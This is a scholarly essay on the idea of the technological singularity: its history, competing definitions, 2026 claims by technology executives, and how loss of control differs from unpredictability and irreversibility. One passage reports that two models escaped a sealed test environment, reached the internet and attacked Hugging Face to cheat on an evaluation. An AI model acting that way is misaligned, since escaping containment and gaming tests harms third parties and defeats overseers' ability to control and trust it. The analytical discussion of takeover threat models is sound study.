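# The technological singularity as loss of control over AI, and its place in the philosophy of technology

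## Where the idea of a technological singularity comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history that accelerating technology would bring about, usually through artificial intelligence (AI) that improves itself. Writers who use the phrase generally expect that after this point people could no longer control technological change, or could no longer understand it, though they disagree about which of the two matters, among other things. The idea combines a word and a mechanism that have separate histories. Mathematicians and physicists had long used the word *singularity* before anyone applied it to history. In the mechanism, a machine good enough at engineering designs a better machine, which then designs a better one again. The word's application to history and the mechanism both appeared in print in the late 1950s, in the work of different people. The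 mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) was the first to bring them together, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value grows without limit. The usual example is 1/x, which has a singularity at x = 0. Its value is 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. The function has no value at zero because division by zero is undefined.

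Now let x stand for the time left until some date. The same curve then describes a quantity that would become infinite on that date. A quantity that doubles every two years grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. To get a singularity, the doublings have to come faster and faster. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives an example that he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that it takes two years of design work to double the speed of computers, and that computers as able as human engineers take over this work. After the first doubling, the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He grants that the laws of physics, as far as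 anyone knows them, rule out the infinity, and he defends the name "singularity" only because the real process might look similar enough.

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a massive star that collapses far enough forms a black hole. The equations then give an infinite density at the centre, which physicists call a singularity. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. The event horizon surrounds the singularity and is the boundary from inside which nothing can escape, not even light. According to Physics Today's *Introducing the black hole*, a traveller who has crossed it can no more come back than turn back a clock. An observer who stays at a safe distance sees only the beginning of the collapse, because signals from the later stages never get out.

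Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return, and no information from inside can get out. Some writers on technology use the horizon as a metaphor for a point of no return, and others use it for a point beyond which nobody can predict what will happen. They also tend to treat the horizon and the singularity as the same thing, although a traveller falling into a black hole would cross the horizon before reaching the singularity.

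### Machines that take control: Butler and Turing

The idea that machines might come to rule predates both the term "technological singularity" and the mechanism proposed for it. *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, from Pessimists Archive, reprints a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper that year. Butler, who had read Darwin, treated machines as a kind of life that evolves with human help. He predicted that they would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth" and called on everyone who wished the human species well to destroy them all. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a people who had given up their machines and put them in a museum because, according to Time's essay *The Mind in the Machine*, they feared the machines would swallow up their souls.

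Alan Turing, the mathematician who had laid the foundations of computer science, took Butler's joke seriously. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) asked his listeners to suppose that thinking machines were possible. He argued that such machines would soon surpass human ability, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way described in *Erewhon*.

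Turing's passage describes loss of control as plainly as any later statement. His reasons are that machines would live long and could talk with one another. He doesn't mention machines designing other machines or progress speeding up, so his conclusion doesn't rely on an intelligence explosion.

### Ulam, von Neumann and the "essential singularity"

The use of "singularity" to describe technological change goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, who contributed to fields from quantum theory to the design of computers and died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) published it the following year as *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in human life. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history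 of the race", after which human affairs as people know them "could not continue".

The whole passage is one sentence on the fifth page, and it does not mention intelligent machines. The phrase could be either Ulam's or von Neumann's, though later writers usually attribute it to von Neumann. Ulam puts quotation marks around a remark of von Neumann's in the sentence just before, but for this one he writes only that "one conversation centered on" the subject. The same sentence already appears in the draft that Ulam sent to Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, at the end of December 1957. In their letters about the draft (Oppenheimer and Ulam 1958), Ulam apologises for having written it in haste, and Oppenheimer replies that he would not change a word.

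In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function follows no trend. The function 1/x has a simpler singularity at zero, where its magnitude grows steadily towards infinity. If x may be a complex number, the function e^(1/x) has an essential singularity at zero. In any neighbourhood of zero, however small, it comes arbitrarily close to every complex value. Ulam does not say whether he meant the phrase in this technical sense. But on the next page he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting political events as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known, which fails at a singular point. It seems a fair guess that both men had the mathematical meaning in mind.

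Von Neumann set out his own view of accelerating technology in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), published in *Fortune*. He described an industrial revolution that kept supplying more energy, easier control and faster communication, each of which made the others more effective. Because human reaction times and habits set the pace, people had mostly used faster technology to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time. Their operations therefore spread over more and more of the globe. This could continue only until there was no room left to expand, a limit he thought the world was then reaching. He dwelt on the dangers of nuclear weapons and the instability of states that could no longer defend themselves. So the crisis he described came from growth reaching a physical limit while humans still set the pace.

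### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, returned several times to the idea that machines could replace people in designing better machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research report based on a lecture he gave in December 1958, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to work on designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

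Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how this would happen in stages. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which he thought was the main difficulty. They could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They educate this machine, teach it how it is made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good predicted "an explosive development in science" at this stage, and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than had ever occurred in any science. The note also refers readers to a statistical journal from 1951, the year of Turing's talk.

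The explosion predicted in 1962 was one of science. The more famous version, an explosion of intelligence, came with Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a monograph he had drafted in 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, he wrote, but he attached a condition about keeping it under control. Chalmers leaves out that condition when he quotes the passage.

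Good writes "unquestionably", but a machine's ability to design a better one does not settle how much better the next one will be, how long the work will take, or whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. His explosion also starts from a machine already far above the human level. He offers one estimate of what it would take to get there from an ordinary human intellect, calling it fairly probable that ultraintelligence could be had for double the cost of a machine with average human abilities. He did not call the event a singularity. Most of the monograph is about how a brain, or an artificial neural network that learns by reward and punishment, might store and recall meanings.

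Later writers have taken most of their vocabulary from this argument. An *intelligence explosion* is the process Good described, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn. *Recursive self-improvement* is any process in which each improvement to an AI system raises its ability to make the next one, whether the steps get larger or smaller. The system may rebuild itself or build a successor. Good had come across this distinction in a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all cognitive tasks. Good called this an ultraintelligent machine. As a yardstick, Chalmers suggests an intellect at least as far above the cleverest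 human as that human is above a mouse. Superintelligence is a level of ability, not a process, so people could in principle build one slowly by their own efforts, without an intelligence explosion.

### Vinge joins the word to the mechanism

Vinge, who was at San Diego State University, remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he said it had struck him that once a machine equalled human intelligence, the creative impetus would soon no longer come from people, and what happened next would be "in some sense unknowable". He published the idea in January 1983 in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time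 at the center of a black hole".

The image of a singularity comes from physics, and Vinge used it to describe a future beyond human understanding. He compared that future to the centre of a black hole, although strictly it is the horizon that hides things from an outside observer. He took his example from his own work as a novelist. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, a novelist has to put a nuclear war in between, so that progress is held back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

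Vinge's recollections do not really support a line of descent from von Neumann through Ulam to him. In 2001 he said that he began to consider precursors when NASA asked him for a talk in the early 1990s, and he mentioned Ulam's obituary of von Neumann in connection with that talk. If that was the order of events, the word "singularity" entered the subject twice, first from mathematics and later from the physics of black holes, and Vinge recognised the earlier use only afterwards.

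The talk became the 1993 essay, in which Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence and Good's paragraph. He thinks von Neumann still had "normal progress" in mind, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argues, there would only be a glut of technical riches. He credits Good with seeing the runaway but says Good did not follow up its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

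Vinge argued that progress would speed up once a greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities in still less time. He compared this with the earlier shift from animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, to humans, who can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would, he thought, be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. From the human point of view, the result would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Exponential growth has no singularity in the mathematical sense, but Vinge used the word for the point where existing models must be discarded.

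In this passage, Vinge grouped acceleration, superintelligence, unpredictability and loss of control under one name, but did little to show that each leads to the next. AI was only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, along with computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also allowed that the sequence might fail. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the increasingly complex work of design, and the world would have very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. He thought people would probably remember this period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

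### Kurzweil and the long curve

Chalmers credits the wider spread of the term to Vinge's essay and to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil returned to Ulam's emphasis on acceleration. He argued that information technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and he extended the trend to human-level machine intelligence and beyond. He expected people to merge with their machines, whereas Good had expected machines to leave people behind. He also conceded that the growth would remain mathematically finite, though it might look like a rupture to those living through it. In the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his earlier predictions of human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

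The hand-over of machine design from people to machines is central to Good's account, because it starts his intelligence explosion, but it matters much less in Kurzweil's. Kurzweil describes the singularity as a steep stretch of a curve that he traces back through the history of technology to the evolution of life, so the curve begins long before there were people who could lose control.

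## What the singularity is said to be

After Kurzweil's book popularized the singularity, people used the term for the acceleration that struck Ulam, the unknowable future that troubled Vinge, Good's machines designing machines, or, often, all three together. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that this mixture was "Singularity paste" and sorted the ideas into three schools. Philosophers have since proposed their own definitions. Encyclopedias and news reports mostly use a different definition, in which technological growth escapes human control.

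### Yudkowsky's three schools

For each school, Yudkowsky gives a core claim, which is fairly modest, and a strong claim, which is not.

He names Kurzweil as an advocate of *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. In the strong version, the change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

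The *event horizon* school is Vinge's. Human brains have produced all progress so far. The core claim is that once technology improves on those brains, through AI or through direct links between brains and computers, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. On this view, a person would have to play chess as well as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to predict its moves, and would likewise have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to predict what it would do.

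Yudkowsky places himself with Good in the *intelligence explosion* school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence arrives before the process reaches any physical limit. If each improvement led on average to only 0.9 others, the process would die out after about ten improvements, including the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). If each led to 1.1 others, there would be about 117 improvements in the fiftieth round alone, and the number would keep rising.

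Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. This forecaster claims to foresee what superhuman minds will do, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after minds that run at the speed of transistors have taken over the research, which contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim. Yudkowsky doesn't work out how these two strong claims conflict with each other, but anyone who predicts a rapid ascent to superintelligence is forecasting a period that, on the strong event-horizon claim, can't be forecast.

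None of the six claims is about control. All of them could be true while people stayed in charge of their machines, and people could also lose control of a machine they had built slowly, with no acceleration.

Yudkowsky also wants a school of thought to have premises and a conclusion, not just a definition. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, placed the singularity at the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Anything that speeds up and later slows down has such a moment, and Yudkowsky objects that nothing interesting follows from it.

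### Chalmers's loose, moderate and strict senses

Chalmers refers to Yudkowsky's schools but orders the meanings of "singularity" from loosest to strictest. In the loose sense, a singularity is any case where "ever-more-rapid technological change leads to unpredictable consequences". In the moderate sense, it is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not the machines also get faster. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity.

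Chalmers illustrates the strict sense with Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each machine is twice as fast as the one before, and assumes that each is also 10% more intelligent. Speed and intelligence then both pass every finite level. Physics rules out this infinity, so a singularity in the strict sense will not happen. The loose sense is broad enough to include much that has already happened. Chalmers calls the moderate sense the core one and uses "singularity" only in that sense.

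Chalmers's moderate sense of "singularity" allows for a slower change than the word "explosion" suggests, even one that takes thirty years. In the argument he builds on it, machines more intelligent than any human lead to superintelligent ones "soon after", which he takes to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. He leaves control out of the definition and treats it as a separate question. He lists the end of the human race among the possible dangers and a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits, and then asks how people might improve the chances of a good outcome.

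### Eden's formula

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) tried to find what the competing accounts have in common. His answer is the formula "singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence."

Eden uses "acceleration" to mean the growth of some quantity, which varies by author. The quantity is intelligence for Good, computing power per dollar for Kurzweil, and economic growth for the economist Robin Hanson. The physicist Eric Chaisson uses energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second for each unit of its mass. Eden uses "discontinuity" to mean a turning point in human history, which might take a few hours or several decades. He uses "superintelligence" to mean minds so far above the human range that IQ scores no longer measure anything useful about them.

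Eden's claim that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share these three features seems too strong. Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but not discontinuity. He argues that, on the scale of cosmic history, the arrival of superintelligence need matter no more than that of earlier complex systems. Eden counts this as a powerful argument against singularity hypotheses. But Chalmers's moderate sense of the term doesn't include a break in history, so a reader could accept Chaisson's whole argument and still expect a singularity in that sense.

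Eden's other, more useful distinction is between authors who expect the superintelligence to be a machine and those, such as Kurzweil, who expect it to be human or posthuman because people will have raised their own intelligence by merging with technology. Eden calls the machine scenario often dystopian and the human one usually utopian, and he blames much of the confusion in the debate on writers who mix them up. The difference bears directly on control, because superintelligent machines would leave people dealing with minds that are not human, whereas if people become superintelligent themselves, the most capable minds on Earth will still be human in some sense, though they may not include everyone's.

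The formula does not mention loss of control, which is only implied. To explain discontinuity, Eden compares the singularity with the event horizon of a black hole and calls the horizon "a point of no return". "Can AI be controlled?" is the first of the open questions at the end of Eden's conclusions.

### Thorstad's definition

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad states the hypothesis exactly so that he can try to refute it. He starts from an earlier definition by Eden and colleagues, which leaves three parts to be specified: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad chooses the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents as the quantity.

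Thorstad distinguishes two senses of "accelerate". Growth rates are usually relative, so going from 1 unit to 2 is the same rate as going from 2 to 4. On the less common absolute measure, going from 1 to 2 is the same as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only on the absolute measure, because its percentage rate stays constant. Hyperbolic growth, where the percentage rate itself rises and the curve would reach infinity at a finite date, accelerates on both. Calling growth "exponential" also does not specify how fast it is. Intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, but only twenty if it doubled every two years. Thorstad therefore takes the hypothesis to predict a sustained period of exponential or even hyperbolic growth, and his reasons for doubting the hypothesis concern that growth.

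Thorstad words the discontinuity in two ways. In his introduction, it is a break beyond which "our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents". In the full statement, growth continues until "human destiny is firmly in control of artificial agents" that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Only the full statement rules out people staying in control of their machines. Human fate can depend on how people handle something that does not control them, as it has with nuclear weapons since 1945. Thorstad does not comment on the change, and his case against the growth assumptions does not depend on which wording he uses. Still, his full statement is a rare scholarly definition that makes loss of control part of the singularity itself.

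### "Uncontrollable" growth in reference works

Loss of control is much more prominent in reference works. An undated copy of a wiki entry on the search site EncycloSearch has the short description "hypothetical point in time when technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible". In the entry's first full sentence, growth becomes "radically faster and uncontrollable" and brings unforeseeable changes to civilisation, but is not called irreversible. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (July 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes, without giving a source, a similar definition in which growth "accelerates beyond human control".

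Richard Sheposh's *Technological singularity* (2024), an entry for the reference publisher EBSCO, is less consistent. In the summary, technology may one day "surpass human control and understanding". In the article itself, the growth of technology will "overwhelm human civilization", and the definition doesn't mention control. Journalists tend to prefer the version with control. Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*, for instance, defines the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself faster than people can "understand or control".

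The wording of the wiki definition probably goes back to Vinge's 1993 essay, which used "singularity" to cover both acceleration and loss of control, though no citation proves this. Vinge expected runaway progress because minds greater than human ones would be driving it, but the wiki definition omits this cause. In that definition, "technological growth" escapes control, though it is not obvious that anyone controlled it in the first place.

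The table compares the definitions. Its last column shows whether people lose control by definition, or only as a possible consequence.

| Definition | What grows | How fast | Break in history | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: accelerating change | Technology in general | Ever faster; on smooth curves in the strong claim | None | Absent |
| Yudkowsky: event horizon | Intelligence, past the human level | Not specified | A future different in kind; wholly unpredictable in the strong claim | Absent |
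| Yudkowsky: intelligence explosion | Intelligence | Each gain sets off more than one other, in the strong claim | A rapid rise to superintelligence, in the strong claim | Absent |
| Chalmers: loose sense | Technology in general | Ever faster | Unpredictable consequences | Absent |
| Chalmers: moderate sense | Machine intelligence | Superintelligence within decades of smarter-than-human AI | Not part of the definition | Left open |
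| Chalmers: strict sense | Speed and intelligence | To infinity in a finite time | A mathematical limit | Absent |
| Eden | Depends on the author | Accelerating | Yes, over hours or decades | Implied by "point of no return" |
| Thorstad | General intelligence of artificial agents | Sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth | Yes | Explicit in the full statement |
| Wiki entry on EncycloSearch | Technology in general | "Radically faster" | Unforeseeable changes to civilisation | Explicit, but of growth |
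| Sheposh | Technology, especially AI | Rapidly | Technology overwhelms civilisation | In the summary only |

### Two tests: the Industrial Revolution and the merger

The Industrial Revolution is a good test of whether a definition is too broad. It satisfies Chalmers's loose sense, since technology changed faster and faster and nobody in 1760 could have predicted the results. It also belongs on any curve of accelerating change. Only the word "hypothetical" excludes it from the wiki definition, because no person or government steered industrial growth as a whole, nobody has reversed it, and it transformed civilisation in ways that people at the time did not foresee. Sheposh's "overwhelm" arguably covers it too, at least from a handloom weaver's point of view. It even fits the definition that Thorstad starts from, if the quantity is economic output per head.

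The definitions that mention intelligence beyond the human level all exclude the Industrial Revolution. Nineteenth-century engineers used machine tools to make better machine tools, which is a kind of feedback loop, but humans designed them. Eden notes that he and his colleagues had left superintelligence out of their earlier definition because they thought it went without saying. The Industrial Revolution shows why a definition should include it, since the singularity is otherwise hard to distinguish from modern history.

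Kurzweil's merger is a useful test of whether a definition is too narrow. *Welcome to the singularity* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) describes it as people using nanotechnology and brain–computer interfaces to escape the limits of their biology and become, in effect, cyborgs. This is a standard case of accelerating change and of Eden's singularity of enhanced humans. It would also fit Yudkowsky's other two schools, because his example of an intelligence explosion is a group of people with brain–computer interfaces who design the next generation of interfaces. It easily meets Chalmers's loose sense but not his strict sense, since Kurzweil expects the growth to stay finite. It is a borderline case of the moderate sense, because Good's mechanism has machines designing machines and a merged person is only partly a machine.

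Under Thorstad's definition, the merger would not be a singularity unless the merged people counted as artificial agents. The reference works leave the question unclear because they do not specify whose control would be lost. If enhanced people could still steer technology, only unenhanced people would have lost control of it. Sheposh does mention merging as one possible result. According to Kahn, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both described merging with computers as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. On that view, the merger that Kurzweil calls the singularity would be a way to prevent the loss of control that the encyclopedias call by the same name.

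### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Since 2025 several heads of technology companies have announced that the singularity has begun. In June of that year Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In January 2026 Musk said "we have entered the singularity" and, as Fair Observer reports, "2026 is the year of Singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying that people were in the "foothills of the singularity". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* dates his remark to May 2026, and Kahn quotes it from a Stanford University podcast.

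Altman went further on the *Relentless* podcast of 25 July: "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including this incident. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made "The singularity is here" the central sentence of a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity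 has begun*).

If "singularity" just means accelerating change, or is used in Chalmers's loose sense, good evidence supports these statements. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 outstanding problems, including some of the most famous in the field. According to Clark, Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Stripe's commercial evidence was that in 2026 the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose by 50% over the year before. Its founders also conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

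Accelerating change, however, gives no reason to pick out a date. Altman makes this point himself in the 2025 essay, where he describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That is a fair description of an exponential curve, because after ten doublings it is the same curve multiplied by 1,024, and an observer at that point sees the same shape as before. The curve therefore can't show that "this is the moment", or that anything in particular happened on 1 January.

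Clark is the one who explains what he means by the singularity. In his lecture, he describes it as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and he thinks convincing evidence that it has begun arrived in 2026. He quotes Vinge in support, but Vinge had in mind progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence. Much of Clark's evidence is about the pace of progress, which puts him close to Chalmers's loose sense. He has a case by his own definition, since mathematicians told Kahn that they might need months or even years to work through the proofs OpenAI had released.

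The claims are harder to defend as statements about an intelligence explosion. In 2025 Altman called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that this was different from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* summarises an essay Clark wrote some months before the lecture, in which he put the chance that an AI system will train a more powerful successor with no human involved by the end of 2028 at about 60%. So by his estimate people still have a part in Good's loop. One could reply that an explosion is a process and can begin before it has got very far. But then "it has begun" is partly a forecast, because the first few rounds of a process in which each improvement leads to 1.1 others are hard to tell from those of one in which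 it leads to 0.9.

Eden's formula fits even worse, because Altman writes that people are "close to building" superintelligence, so they had not yet built it, and he describes a smooth curve rather than a discontinuity. His forecast also conflicts with the strong event-horizon claim, since he says he has crossed the horizon yet predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. The core event-horizon claim depends on whether AI has surpassed human intelligence, and Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, deny that the question makes sense. The Week quotes them as writing that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing": AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Their objection also applies to Chalmers and Thorstad, who both assume, for the sake of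 argument, that intelligence can be compared between people and machines.

None of the speakers claims that people have lost control, so the statements are false under Thorstad's full definition and the wiki's. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega* ("Anthropic's co-founder warns") reports that Clark rejects the idea outright, judging that AI was still under human control despite several escapes from test environments and that a few years remained to put safeguards in place. The same report explains the singularity as the moment when AI's development starts to outrun people's ability to control it. Clark's two claims are in tension under that definition, but not under his own. ABC7 News's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* similarly reports that Altman had announced progress that "may prove difficult to fully control", though the words it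 quotes from him are about how wonderful the singularity will be.

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for a singularity in the control sense, but it is not very strong evidence. Brian Jackson, an analyst at the Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the test environment would be only one part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models in the attack were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

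Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, offered a different response. In remarks to Business Insider that The Week quotes, he compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone falling in would "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, while everything around them "still seems the same as before". People might therefore pass the point of no return without noticing. If nobody can feel the crossing, ordinary life doesn't refute Altman's claim, but a feeling of having crossed isn't evidence for it either. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass and spin, but nobody has a comparable formula for history. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement and pointed out that current systems don't keep learning as they work. He said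 using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Marcus complained that, so far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. The complaint is fair to Musk and to Altman, whose essay describes what the singularity will feel like ("wonders become routine, and then table stakes") without defining it. Clark's definition came three months later. Marcus then tried several definitions and found that the claim failed under each. He argued that growth is not beyond human control, because people can still shut the systems off. The attack on Hugging Face, he added, began with a test that a person had launched and that a physical firewall would have contained. He also argued that people have not merged with machines and that the future has not become impossible to foresee. Nor, in his view, does AI meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent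 machine. Of ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, he credited current systems with no more than two, though he made that count in July, before OpenAI released its mathematics. He did not try Chalmers's loose sense of the term, under which the executives are most nearly right but which the Industrial Revolution also satisfies.

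## Uncontrollable, unpredictable and irreversible: three different claims

The singularity is usually defined as technological growth that becomes uncontrollable and irreversible and changes civilisation in ways nobody can foresee. This definition contains three separate claims, namely that people cannot control the process while it runs, that they cannot undo its results, and that they cannot predict it in advance. Encyclopedias and journalists both conflate these claims. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people might lose control of self-improving AI, Common Dreams said humanity was approaching "a technological point of no return", although people can lose control of something and later regain it.

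### Telling the claims apart

A householder can use a thermostat to control a room's temperature, keeping it at 20°C, without being able to predict when someone will open a window or when the heating will run. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives sunrise as the opposite case. People can predict it but can hardly claim to control it, because it happens whatever they do.

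Control and reversibility are also independent. A demolition crew that drops a factory chimney exactly where it planned has full control of something that nobody can undo. A driver who skids on ice loses control for a second or two, then continues as before once the tyres grip. Prediction and reversibility are independent as well. A cook knows what boiling will do to an egg but cannot unboil it, and a card player can't foresee the order of a shuffled pack but can sort it again in a minute.

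Control requires some prediction, though not of the details. The householder can't say when the heating will run, but she can say that the room will stay at about 20°C. If she couldn't predict even that, she would not be in control of the temperature. So if people could predict nothing about a process, they would not be in control of it. But people can predict things they don't control, such as the sunrise.

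Irreversibility mostly affects how much a loss of control matters. A driver who skids in an empty car park loses control just as much as one who skids on a cliff road, but only the driver in the car park gets a second chance.

### Runaway growth and runaway machines

In the wiki definition, the singularity is technological growth that escapes control, whereas people who worry about losing control of AI usually mean a particular system or group of systems. For example, every driver can steer and brake, but no driver, company or government decides how many cars the world will have in twenty years or what they will do to its towns. Conversely, a goods train whose brakes have failed is out of control even if railway technology has hardly changed in decades. Better brakes would help with the train but not with the growth of traffic, which people can influence only through laws, taxes and agreements.

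The French thinker Jacques Ellul and others made the claim about technology as a whole, and their version does not depend on any machine misbehaving. With AI, growth might escape control because individual systems did, as in Vinge's runaway. It might also escape while every system obeyed its owner, if competition forced a pace that no owner would have chosen. A single company could then stop its own models without stopping the field. OpenAI has described its own position in roughly this way. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"), the company said that it had suspended work on its most capable models, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. It wanted common standards so that more cautious companies would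 not fall behind.

### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most widely backed definition of loss of control. It was written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control scenarios as ones in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition includes two of the three claims, because the systems must be uncontrolled and the situation must be irreversible, or nearly so. It doesn't require unpredictability, since people might be able to predict exactly what such a system would do next and still be unable to stop it.

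The 2025 edition, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), had slightly different wording, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A path can be clear and still ruinous, for instance if the only way to stop a system were to switch off every data centre in the world. The newer wording fits that case better than the 2025 wording. It also defines irreversibility by what people could do, whereas "no clear path" might only mean that nobody has found the way back yet.

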